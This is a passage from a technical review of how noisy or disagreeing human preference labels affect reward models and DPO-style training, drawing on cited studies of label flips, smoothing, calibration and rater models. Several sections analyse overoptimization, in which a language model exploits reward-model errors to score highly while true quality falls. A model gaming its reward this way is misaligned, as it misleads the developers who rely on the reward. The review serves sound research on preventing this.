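Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the flip test on HH-RLHF with two other base models, of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Reversing 10 percent of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30 percent still left its accuracy above 61 percent. Its average reward gap shrank much faster and had halved by a flip rate of about 16 percent. The larger model's gap halved at about 33 percent. Under the formula for unlimited data, a gap should halve at 25 percent for near ties and sooner for lopsided pairs (at about 19 percent for a 90-to-10 pair). The smaller model's result fits this, but the larger model's gap halved at a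 higher flip rate than the formula allows, so real training follows the formula only loosely.

Steady accuracy can also hide changes in what the reward model has learned. At a flip rate of 10 percent, Wu's smaller model reversed its ranking on 11 percent of the test pairs, though its accuracy barely changed. Two models trained on the same clean labels would also disagree on some pairs, so noise may not have caused all of these reversals. More worryingly, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at a flip rate of 30 percent. As the labels became less informative, the model relied more on length, a surface feature.

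The gain from best-of-n also shrank steadily as Wu reversed more labels. The reversals must have changed the order of some answers, because best-of-n would have picked the same answers if only the gaps between scores had narrowed. But Wu judged quality with the reward model trained on the original labels, so any departure from that model's ranking counted as a loss.

### Random labels on a seven-point scale

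Some datasets record preference strength as well as direction. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, where labels run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Their loss function uses learned thresholds to divide reward gaps into the seven levels. To test robustness, they replaced a share of the labels with random ones and measured accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another set of test pairs.

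| Labels replaced at random | Labels with the direction reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

A random label is much less harmful than a flipped one. If the rater preferred A, three of the seven equally likely levels reverse the preference, three keep its direction and one records a tie, so replacing 25 percent of the labels reverses about 11 percent of them. The random labels favour neither answer on average, so the share of the signal that remains equals the share of labels not replaced. Replacing half the labels weakens the signal as much as flipping 25 percent of them would in binary data, and replacing a quarter as much as flipping 12.5 percent.

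In the main text, Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance at 25 percent noise "matches the clean baseline". This is true on RM-Bench, but on RewardBench the error rate rose by a quarter, from 15.7 to 19.6 percent. Part of that rise may be chance, because scores also varied in a milder test that shifted labels up or down by one level. RewardBench accuracy was 0.808 with 75 percent of the labels shifted and 0.846 with all of them shifted. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses it, so robustness to shifts is not evidence of robustness to flips.

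The experiment is also relevant to memorization. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced every label with a random one, the model's fit to its training labels barely improved over five passes through the data. The image networks described earlier did fit random labels, but only with more passes.

### A guarantee for well-separated data

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that random label flips can be almost harmless to DPO and related methods under certain conditions. They represent each prompt by the language model's internal state after reading it, treated as a point on a high-dimensional sphere. The points form two clusters in clearly different directions, and the correct reply for one cluster is the wrong reply for the other. Each label flips independently with probability η, and training stops early, while the loss is still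 within a constant factor of its starting value.

Early in training, what the model learns depends mostly on the direction from one label's average point to the other's. If labels are flipped at random, a share 1 − η of each labelled group comes from the right cluster and a share η from the wrong one. The difference between the two averages is then 1 − 2η times the true difference. It is shorter but on average has the same direction, so the model still learns to separate the clusters in the right place. With few examples, chance variation can change the direction, especially when the difference is short.

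Im and Li prove that the share of new examples that the model gets wrong is at most

c × exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where d is the number of dimensions, γ measures how tightly the points cluster, and c is a constant. The flip rate does not appear in this bound. It matters only for whether the bound applies, which requires η to stay below one half by a margin proportional to ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N), where N is the number of training examples. With the constant from the lemma behind the theorem and γ = 1, the permitted flip rate is about 13 percent for 1,000 examples, 36 percent for 10,000 and 45 percent for 100,000. For loosely clustered data, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2η)²), apart from logarithmic factors. This contains the same multiplier as the price of detecting a near tie.

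The bound describes a threshold, and their experiments show a similar pattern. They trained Llama models on statements about particular behaviours, with short replies, and reversed up to half of the labels. Accuracy fell only at high flip rates for "willingness to make acausal trades", where the model's internal states for the two groups were far apart, but at lower rates for "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were closer together. An instruction-tuned model separated the groups best and was the most robust to flipped labels, while a smaller model was the worst at both.

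These conditions are demanding, because separating two distinct clusters is much simpler than judging which of two long answers is better, and close calls are by definition poorly separated. Im and Li also assume that training is too short for the network to memorize individual labels. That assumption suits developers who make one pass through the data, but the theorem can't be used to rebut the memorization argument for those who train longer.

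### When mistakes depend on the answers

Im and Li expect their result to hold with the average flip rate when the rate varies from one example to another. This would be true if the variation were unrelated to content. But if raters make more mistakes on certain kinds of answers, the difference between the averages can change direction as well as length, and more data will not correct the direction.

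Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random label flips with flips that depend on answer length, using DPO on HH-RLHF. A model trained on the original labels ranked 63.3 percent of test pairs correctly. Reversing 30 percent of the labels at random lowered this to 58.5 percent. Reversing the same share based on answer length, so that shorter answers won more often, lowered it to 54.3 percent. Random flips removed about a third of the model's lead over guessing, and length-dependent flips removed about two thirds.

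Wu found that the closeness of the pairs also matters. Reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while reversing the 30 percent with the widest gaps left most of it intact. Gao, Alon and Metzler found noise concentrated on close pairs no worse than random noise, but in their experiment the label on a close pair was never more likely to be wrong than right. Wu reversed every pair in the chosen group, so the labels there were consistently wrong.

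Mistakes can change a ranking even when every label is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose raters rarely doubt a preference for the longer answer and reverse only 10 percent of those choices, but reverse 40 percent when they prefer the shorter one. For a pair where 60 percent of people prefer the shorter answer, the longer one wins 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 60 percent, of the recorded comparisons. The overall flip rate for this pair is 28 percent, which would not change the ranking if mistakes were independent of length. Because they depend on length here, collecting more comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong preference.

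## The view that noise regularizes reward models and records preference strength

Two arguments support the view that noise helps, and people often confuse them. One is that disagreement regularizes the reward model by limiting reward gaps, and the other is that it records preference strength. They depend on different kinds of noise. Random flips at a constant rate can limit the gaps, but errors carry information about preference strength only if they become rarer as the preference gets stronger.

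### How flips limit the gap

When every rater prefers A to B, no finite gap Δ minimizes the standard loss −log σ(Δ). The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.288 at a gap of 1.099 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10.

Now suppose a slip reverses each label with probability η. The expected loss becomes

−(1 − η) log σ(Δ) − η log σ(−Δ)

Its slope is σ(Δ) − (1 − η), which is zero when the model gives A a probability of 1 − η. The best gap is therefore

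Δ = log((1 − η)/η)

For pairs on which raters would otherwise agree, the reward gap that minimizes expected loss is 2.197 at a flip rate of 10 percent, 1.099 at 25 percent and 0.405 at 40 percent. At 25 percent, widening the gap from 1.099 to 5 raises the expected loss from 0.562 to 1.257, so training penalizes a reward model that becomes too confident. Flips also shrink the best gap on pairs where opinion was already divided, although that gap would be finite even without flips.

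### One vote is always unanimous

Few pairs in a preference dataset get 100 votes. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that a few votes can be unanimous even when the population is divided. If 80 percent of people prefer A, the correct reward gap is log 4, or 1.386. But three raters will all choose A about half the time, and a single vote is always unanimous. When the votes are unanimous, the reward gap that fits them best is infinite.

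If the reward gap between A and B is infinite, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reduces the probability of B to zero, however large the penalty's weight λ is. The best language model under this penalty multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(Δ/λ), where Δ is the gap, so a gap of 1.386 with λ = 0.5 multiplies the odds by 16.

DPO has no separate reward model to limit the problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the log-odds of winning with the probability of winning. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the KL penalty still constrains the policy. If raters always prefer A to B and the comparisons draw both answers equally often, IPO multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.5/λ), or 2.7 when λ = 0.5. The paper's experiments use only toy problems.

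Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a stronger result about DPO. They assume that each answer appears in only one pair and that the language model can set each answer's probability freely. The DPO loss is then lowest when every rejected answer has zero probability. The chosen answers need only a probability above zero, so the language model may put nearly all of its probability on answers that never appeared in the training data. The weight of the KL penalty affects how fast training approaches this outcome but doesn't change the outcome. The assumptions are extreme, but Fisch and colleagues argue that they are closer to practice than they look, because most datasets have one or a few labels per pair and language models have billions of parameters.

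Their remedy is to bring back a separate reward model, whose gaps ordinary regularization can keep finite. Developers train this model first, then train the language model so that the gaps implied by its probabilities match the reward model's. A more cautious version uses several plausible reward models and optimizes for the worst case among them. These methods did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data.

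Both papers support the premise that overconfident gaps cause problems, but neither relies on rater noise to fix them. Random flips would not help in the setting that Fisch and colleagues analyse. If the model can set the gap for each pair separately, a reversed label sends that pair's gap to infinity in the wrong direction. Flips limit a gap only when the network treats many pairs as similar, so that correct and reversed labels push the same gap in opposite directions. Memorization happens under the opposite condition, when the network can fit each pair separately, so the same noise can appear to help in one training run and hurt in another.

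Separate reward models may also need the safeguard less. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models tend to underfit in practice, which keeps the gaps between their rewards finite and lets the KL penalty work.

### Label smoothing and random flips

Label smoothing limits the gap without reversing any labels. The developer picks a number ε and trains the reward model to give the recorded winner a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1. The loss on each comparison is

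−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ)

where Δ is the recorded winner's score minus the loser's. When ε = η, this is exactly the expected loss under random flips. Papers on classification often measure smoothing by the share of the target that they spread evenly over all possible labels. With two labels, half of that share goes back to the winner, so their strength is 2ε.

Unlike smoothing, random label flips introduce sampling error. Among 100 similar pairs with a clear winner and a flip rate of 10 percent, ten labels are reversed on average, with a standard deviation of three. Most datasets will therefore have between four and 16 reversed labels, which puts the best reward gap between 3.18 and 1.66. Smoothing always sets it at 2.197. With only ten such pairs, there is a 35 percent chance that no label flips, in which case nothing limits the gap.

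*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves the general result that training on labels drawn at random from a distribution has the same expected loss as training on the distribution itself, but the random draws add variance to each training step. For the reward gap, the added variance is η(1 − η), where η is the flip rate. This is 0.09 at a flip rate of 10 percent and 0.19 at 25 percent.

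Some evidence from image recognition suggests that this extra variance is useful. At every training step in *DisturbLabel*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of a randomly chosen share of the images with labels drawn at random from all the classes. The error rate fell from 0.86 to 0.66 percent on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 10.92 to 6.38 percent when they trained on only 600 of the 60,000 digits. Replacing 10 or 20 percent of the labels beat ordinary training, while replacing 50 percent slowed training and gave lower accuracy than the smaller rates. Softened targets with the same expected gradient hardly improved on ordinary training. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging, because each step trains the network on a slightly different set of labels.

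Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found a much smaller advantage. They used CIFAR-10H, which contains 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 51 people. Training on the full vote shares gave a loss of 0.510 on held-out photographs. Training on one randomly drawn vote per photograph, redrawn at the start of each pass, gave 0.505, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only five votes per photograph, the random draws gave a slightly lower loss, 0.560 against 0.586, but five runs of each method are too few to show whether the difference is real.

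Careless raters are a poor substitute for DisturbLabel because their mistakes stay in the dataset on every pass. Xie and colleagues redrew the random labels throughout training, so an image with a wrong label at one step had the right label at most others. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested the difference by keeping each random draw for longer over 200 passes.

| Passes before a new draw | Loss on held-out photographs |
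|---|---|
| 1 | 0.503 |
| 5 | 0.546 |
| 10 | 0.605 |
| 50 | 0.669 |

The labels in every row came from the same votes, so repeating the labels caused the damage. Xie and colleagues make the same distinction, warning that real annotation errors may do harm even though deliberate noise helps. The distinction largely disappears when a reward model trains for a single pass, because each label counts only once. But a single pass also leaves less overfitting for the noise to prevent.

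Raters also tend to make errors on the wrong pairs for regularization. *Disturbing Target Values for Neural Network Regularization* (2021) proposes a variant of DisturbLabel that replaces a label only if the network already predicts it with confidence, on the hypothesis that such labels cause overfitting. In preference data, these would mostly be labels on pairs with an obvious winner, where raters seldom err. They err mostly on close calls, where the reward gap should be small anyway. If errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula, raters reverse the label on a pair with a true gap of 5 only once in about 150 comparisons, so a few votes on it will nearly always be unanimous.

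### Better calibration after label flips

The best evidence that noise limits overconfidence in reward models themselves is an experiment by Shen and colleagues. Reversing 30 percent of the UltraFeedback training labels more than halved the calibration error on pairs from RewardBench. They did not flip the RewardBench labels, so the improvement is not a side effect of noisy test labels.

To measure calibration, they entered each test pair in both orders and compared the model's probability that the first answer wins with how often it did. Test sets usually list the winner first, so without this step the first answer would win every time, and a model that correctly gave it an 80 percent chance would look miscalibrated.

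Because each pair is entered in both orders, the first answer wins exactly half the time, so a model that predicts 50 percent for every pair has a calibration error of zero even though it cannot rank answers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this, and their reward models move toward such predictions as the flip rate approaches 50 percent. A falling calibration error is therefore an improvement only if the model still ranks answers well, which it mostly did in this experiment.

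The benefit also depends on how overconfident the model was initially. Suppose a reward model ranks 80 percent of test pairs correctly but is 98 percent confident about every one, so its calibration error is 0.18. If flipped labels don't change its ranking, a flip rate of 20 percent lowers its confidence to about 79 percent and nearly removes the error. A flip rate of 40 percent lowers its confidence to 60 percent, which makes it underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.20. Raters don't choose their error rate to suit the model, so any improvement in calibration is partly luck.

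### What errors reveal about distance

The information argument concerns what the reward model can learn even from unlimited data. Suppose answer A has a true score of 2.2 and answer C has a true score of 0. Answer B is either almost as good as A, with a score of 2.0, or almost as bad as C, with a score of 0.2. The table shows how often three raters would choose the better answer in each pair.

| Rater | B's true score | A over B | B over C | A over C |
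|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 2.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Never errs | 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slips at random 25% of the time | 2.0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Slips at random 25% of the time | 0.2 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follows the Bradley–Terry formula | 2.0 | 55% | 88% | 90% |
| Follows the Bradley–Terry formula | 0.2 | 88% | 55% | 90% |

The perfect rater makes the same choices in both cases, so no amount of data from that rater would show where B lies. Random slips do not help, because they are equally common in every pair. Only the Bradley–Terry rater's choices show where B lies, because that rater chooses less consistently when the answers are closer in quality.

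Best-of-n doesn't need this information, only the order of the answers. Reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so the distances between scores matter too. A developer might have to choose between a language model that always gives B and one that gives A half the time and C half the time. The second averages 1.1, so the first is better if B scores 2.0 but worse if B scores 0.2. A reward model that gives only the order A, B, C can't be used to choose between them.

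*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows more generally that many different reward functions can fit the same data perfectly, even when the data are unlimited. This ambiguity is harmful only if those functions lead to different decisions. Error-free comparisons identify only the order of the options, while comparisons with Bradley–Terry errors also carry information about how far apart their rewards are. This result depends on that form of error and does not extend to noise in general.

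To compare more and less careful raters, researchers often multiply the gap Δ by a number β, so that the rater chooses A with probability σ(βΔ). A rater with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β almost never errs. If β is known and the true gap is 1, measuring the gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes roughly 100 / (β² σ(β)(1 − σ(β))) labels.

| β | How often the rater chooses the better answer | Labels needed |
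|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 230 |
| 4 | 98% | 350 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

The best rater for this purpose errs about 8 percent of the time. A rater who almost never errs is far less useful than one who errs in more than a quarter of comparisons, because the developer would have to wait a very long time to see any mistakes. The ideal β is higher when the gap is smaller, so no single rater is best for every pair. If the developer only wants to know which answer is better, and not by how much, a more careful rater is always preferable.

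Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, build an algorithm on this idea. It keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and, before each comparison, calculates which rater's answer would improve that distribution most on average. The algorithm often selects a less careful rater, and it outperformed always asking the most careful one. Barnett and colleagues assume that every rater's β is known in advance, but developers of reward models do not know these values.

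### When perfect choices reveal nothing

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) extend the argument from comparisons to behaviour in general. They use mutual information to measure how much an observer can learn about what people want by watching what they do. Mutual information here is the average drop in the observer's uncertainty about a person's goals once the observer knows how the person acts.

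One of their theorems concerns a person who repeatedly faces the same choice between two actions. They prove that, for any number of possible reward functions, there are cases in which perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about which one the person has, while noisy behaviour of the Bradley–Terry type identifies it exactly. Suppose the same action is always better, but by an amount that depends on the person's goals. A perfectly rational person picks that action every time, whatever the amount. If the person is noisy, they pick it more often the larger the amount is, so the exact frequency identifies their goals. The theorem assumes that the observer knows this frequency exactly, and in practice estimating it takes many observations.

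Chan and colleagues then simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including random error, short-sightedness and excessive optimism, in 20 small decision problems with 64 possible reward functions each. The observer always knew the kind and strength of the person's irrationality. For seven of the eight kinds, there was some strength at which the observer learned more from the irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. The advantage grew as the observed behaviour got longer.

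A driving simulation with four possible reward functions gave a similar result. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way whatever their goals, so the observer learned almost nothing about those goals (0.004 out of a possible 1.386). Drivers who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Their behaviour therefore differed with their goals, and the observer gained 0.696, about half the maximum.

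These results support the idea behind the information argument, but they set an upper limit on what noise can contribute, because the observer in the simulations has the right model of the person's mistakes. A developer who trains a reward model with the standard loss assumes that every rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula, whether or not they do.

### When raters do not fit the formula

Chan and colleagues also tested an observer that made the standard but false assumption that every irrational person is merely noisy. The observer's conclusions became much worse, in some cases worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. The loss from using the wrong model was far larger than any difference between kinds of irrationality.

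In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far ahead for them to consider. An observer who assumes random error concludes that the person values the two rewards about equally. A rater who judges long answers by their opening paragraph could distort a reward model in the same way. The rater's choices would be consistent, and the model would record that consistency as strong preference.

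Even without knowing how strong the irrationality was, an observer that modeled the right kind often beat the standard assumption. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports a related result from a user study in which people taught a system through demonstrations and comparisons. Estimating each person's β helped with the demonstrations, which were designed to be hard, but made no difference with the comparisons, which were designed to be easy.

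Even raters with purely random errors pose a problem if β is unknown. A gap of 1 judged by a rater with β = 2 and a gap of 2 judged by a rater with β = 1 both produce 88 percent agreement, so one rater's comparisons reveal the relative sizes of gaps but not their absolute sizes. This is tolerable because the developer sets the weight of the KL penalty by trial and error anyway, but it becomes a bigger problem if β differs between topics. Raters who are careless about code and careful about poetry would make every difference in code quality look small.

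The most serious objection is that different kinds of disagreement can produce the same labels. Suppose 70 percent of the labels on a pair favour A. Every rater might mildly prefer A and choose it 70 percent of the time, or 70 percent of raters might always choose A while the rest always choose B. The Bradley–Terry gap is 0.847 in both cases, but it measures how strongly people prefer A only in the first case. In the second, it measures how many of them do. These can differ greatly, as in the earlier example where 30 raters cared ten times as much as the other 70.

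*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) summarizes a proof that the problem is general. When raters have different preferences, no finite dataset of only pairwise choices can identify how those preferences are distributed. Identifying the distribution requires rankings of three or more answers. Asking the same rater about the same pair twice would also help, because raters would repeat their choice 58 percent of the time in the first case above and always in the second.

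Some patterns of choice do not fit any set of scores. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for instance if a different quality stands out in each pair. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) works out when Bradley–Terry scores can represent a set of preferences. When they cannot, the gaps between pairs do not add up, as also happens with random flips, and the reward model's distances are a compromise between conflicting measurements.

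### Human disagreement against artificial softening

If disagreement carries information, training on it should work better than label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount. Three studies from 2026 test this in classification, where a model assigns a text or image to a category. None of them trained a reward model.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained the same language model on the majority vote, on majority votes smoothed at five strengths, and on soft labels, meaning the share of people who chose each option. Smoothing strength is the share of the target spread evenly over the three options. Kohli then measured the mismatch between the model's probabilities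 and the human vote shares (KL distance, lower is better), and the correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement.

| Training target | Mismatch, all items | Mismatch, clearest third | Mismatch, most contested third | Correlation with human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.226 | 0.158 | 0.299 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothing, 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.265 | 0.143 | 0.446 |
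| Soft labels | 0.136 | 0.121 | 0.167 | 0.643 |

Smoothing reduced the overall mismatch, but it made the model no better at recognizing which items people disagree about. Strong smoothing improved the match on contested items but worsened it on clear ones. The soft labels avoided this trade-off and made little difference to accuracy, which was 77.8 percent compared with 76.9 percent for majority votes. They kept their advantage when Kohli trained on the votes of 80 people and tested against the other 20, so the model had learned more than the quirks of particular annotators.

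Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found similar results with photographs. Soft labels gave a loss of 0.510 on held-out photographs, compared with 0.626 for label smoothing and 0.728 for majority votes. Calibration error was 0.019 with soft labels, 0.060 with smoothing and 0.070 with majority votes.

Kohli also varied the number of annotators per item. Three annotators gave 81 percent of the improvement in mismatch that 100 annotators gave, but only 51 percent of the improvement in recognizing contested items. With twenty annotators, these figures rose to 94 and 89 percent, respectively. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, which seems to weaken the argument that noise records preference strength.

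A single label per item may still be enough if the dataset is large. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that one random vote per item has the same expected loss as the full vote shares, so a network can learn how much raters disagree by pooling similar items. Majority votes don't allow this, because a three-to-two split and a five-to-nothing split produce the same label. How well pooling works for reward models depends on how many similar pairs the dataset contains.

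### Getting the same benefit more cheaply

Critics of the regularization argument can accept its claims about overconfidence and still object that noise increases the number of labels needed. At a flip rate of 25 percent, a developer needs about four times as many labels to measure a near tie as well as it could without flips. Label smoothing limits the gap between the answers' scores without reversing any labels. Temperature scaling is another option. It divides all of a trained model's scores by one number, chosen so that the model's confidence matches its accuracy on held-out data, and does not change how the model ranks answers.

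Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, measured how much such adjustments help. Five people had rated the severity of each of 9,553 cyberbullying comments and were unanimous on only 4.1 percent. The researchers trained a model on the majority votes and compared its probabilities with the actual vote shares. Their main measure was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences, so lower is better.

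| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Majority votes, no adjustment | 0.294 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.182 |
| More flexible adjustment, fitted to majority votes | 0.164 |
| More flexible adjustment, fitted to vote shares | 0.144 |
| Retraining on vote shares, then the same adjustment | 0.137 |

Temperature scaling alone produced 71 percent of the total improvement, without using any information about disagreement. Retraining on the vote shares added very little after the flexible adjustment. That adjustment has only 12 parameters, and it worked almost as well when Bisharat and colleagues fitted it to one vote per comment instead of five. Temperature scaling also produced most of the improvement on a dataset about irony. On a dataset about abuse, it closed only about a quarter of the gap between the unadjusted model and the best possible score.

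This study and Kohli mostly measure different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In Kohli, simple methods also did well at matching vote shares. The best combination of smoothing and temperature scaling reached a mismatch of 0.161, about 70 percent of the way from majority votes to soft labels. It was hardly better than majority votes at recognizing contested items, with a correlation of 0.494. Such methods can correct a model's average confidence but add no information about which items are close calls.

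The same division probably holds for reward models. Smoothing or temperature scaling can provide most of the regularization benefit claimed for noise, so that benefit is no reason to prefer careless raters to careful ones. Temperature scaling has limits, though. It divides every reward gap by the same number, so an absurdly large gap of 20 stays five times as large as an ordinary gap of 4. It also needs trustworthy held-out labels, since a temperature fitted to noisy labels makes the model match the noisy frequencies.

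Neither method can replace the information in graded disagreement. But developers can also get that information by asking raters to mark an answer as "much better" or "slightly better", instead of inferring preference strength from their mistakes. People use such scales differently, so these ratings are noisy too. If a dataset already has several votes per pair, developers can keep the vote shares without collecting more labels. A four-to-one split then sets the target gap at 1.386, while a majority vote would set no limit on the gap.

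## Whether a less confident reward model is harder to exploit

The claim that noise helps is about more than calibration. If disagreement keeps reward gaps small, a language model should gain less reward from answers that the reward model overrates, so optimization should do less damage. The calibration results of Shen and colleagues can't settle this, because calibration error is an average over test pairs, while optimization finds the answers that the reward model is most wrong about.

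### What smaller gaps change

Best-of-n keeps the answer with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. If a developer divides every score by ten, or applies any other function that preserves their order, best-of-n picks the same answers. In the earlier three-answer example, heavy selection nearly always picked a rare, overrated answer, and it would still do so if the three scores differed by only a thousandth of a point.

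Reinforcement learning weighs the scores against the KL penalty, so their size does matter. Multiplying every score by a constant c changes the objective to

c × average score − λ × KL = c × (average score − (λ/c) × KL)

The c in front doesn't affect which language model does best, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling λ. A developer who wants this protection can therefore keep the clean labels and raise the penalty. If the labels are noisy and the developer tunes λ to reach a particular KL, the tuning will undo the protection, perhaps without the developer noticing.

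Random label flips shrink wide reward gaps more than narrow ones, so their effect is not quite the same as that of a heavier penalty. The table shows how much reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one, given unlimited labels.

| True preference | Clean labels, λ = 0.5 | 25% flips, λ = 0.5 | Clean labels, λ = 2.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 9,801 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
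| 60 to 40 | 2.25 | 1.49 | 1.21 |

The heavier penalty restrains the lopsided pair as much as the flips do, but it also removes more of the push toward the better answer in the close pair. Flips act more like a limit on the gap, as label smoothing does, and that limit does not affect best-of-n as long as the order of the answers stays the same.

Smaller score gaps can also make a reward model look safer than it is. Razin and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning can be very slow when the likely answers get nearly equal scores. After a fixed number of training steps, a language model trained on shrunken scores may simply have moved less from its starting point. A fair test compares true quality at the same KL distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found no clear benefit from the KL penalty when they made that comparison.

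### How noise adds errors that optimization can find

To exploit a reward model, optimization needs an answer that ranks too high. Flipped labels can create one wherever the data are thin.

Suppose a language model gives answer A 50 percent of the time, B 49 percent and C 1 percent, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Raters choose the better answer unless they slip. The dataset has a thousand comparisons of A with B but only one of A with C. At a flip rate of 25 percent, the reward model still ranks A above B, but the single comparison of A with C has a 25 percent chance of being mislabeled, in which case the reward model ranks C first. The table shows the average true quality of the answer that best-of-n picks.

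| n | No flips | 25% flips, label on C reversed | 25% flips, average over both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Without flips, quality levels off at 0.90. With flips, it rises and then falls, which is overoptimization. The flips made the reward model less confident about A and B, where the best gap is now 1.099 instead of unlimited. But high confidence was harmless there because the ranking was right. On C, where the ranking may be wrong, there is only one label, so no other label can disagree with it and the gap is still unlimited.

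Real reward models give similar answers similar scores rather than scoring each one separately, so labels on common answers help the model rank rare ones that resemble them. But a language model can produce very many rare answers, and heavy optimization can exploit the reward model by finding just one that ranks too high. If the example had 100 unrelated bad answers like C, each with one comparison, about 25 of them would outrank A.

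More labels reduce the problem, but the smaller gaps don't offset it. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on a pair and the dataset has 100 labels for it. Flipping 25 percent of the labels halves the expected gap, from 0.405 to 0.201, while the random error in the gap stays at about 0.2. The chance that the labels favour the wrong answer rises from about 2 percent to about 16 percent. Rescaling the scores to restore the original gap would also double the error.

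Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) proved in *Sail into the Headwind* that errors of this kind can mislead DPO and similar methods even when no rater slips. Their raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so they prefer the worse of two answers 27 percent of the time when the rewards differ by one unit. A bad answer that appears in only one comparison may win by chance, and training then raises its probability. In their example, there are three answers with rewards between 0 and 1, and most of the data cover the best one. DPO and IPO still have at least a 1/(e(1 + e)) chance, or about 10 percent, of ending up more than 0.15 below the best achievable reward. This bound is 1/e, roughly the chance that an event expected once happens exactly once, multiplied by 1/(1 + e), the 27 percent above.

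The result holds for a KL penalty of any weight. Staying close to the starting model does not help enough, because the starting model may already give the bad answer fairly often. Rashidinejad and Tian also prove the reverse case, in which a good answer loses the only comparison it appears in and training makes a good language model worse.

When data are plentiful, these same graded errors reveal the distances between answers. With only one label on an answer, they reveal very little and can cause it to be ranked wrongly against a competing answer. The proofs show only that such failures are possible, since Rashidinejad and Tian chose the three answers to produce them. The proofs also allow the dataset to come from a different language model than the one being trained, which makes it easier for an answer to be common in one model's output and rare in the other's.

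### Flipped labels in simulated raters

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence on noise and exploitation. They wanted a cheap substitute for human raters and found that it reproduced overoptimization only when they made its ratings inconsistent.

Dubois and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and collected labels on pairs of its answers to 10,000 instructions. The labels came from crowd workers and two kinds of simulated rater. One was a single GPT-4 prompt with random sampling switched off, and the other was a pool of 13 prompts for three OpenAI models, with 25 percent of its labels flipped at random. They measured variability as how often one label differed from the majority of three others. They then trained reward models on each set of labels and optimized against them with best-of-n and with PPO, a common reinforcement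 learning algorithm.

| Source of labels | Variability | Overoptimization | Human win rate after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
| 13 prompts with 25% flips | 0.43 | Yes | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No | 50% |

Quality rose and then fell as optimization continued with labels from the crowd workers and the noisy pool, but it kept rising with labels from the GPT-4 prompt. Those low-noise labels would have led a developer to optimize much further than the human data supported. They also made best-of-1,024 look far better than PPO, whereas PPO did better in the human results.

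In the overoptimization column, the same kind of judge that labelled the preferences also scored the finished answers. For the noisy pool, that judge was the 13 prompts without flips. The column therefore measures only whether optimization exploited the reward model's failure to learn its labellers' preferences. If the language model had learned to exploit a quirk of GPT-4, GPT-4 would have scored that as an improvement.

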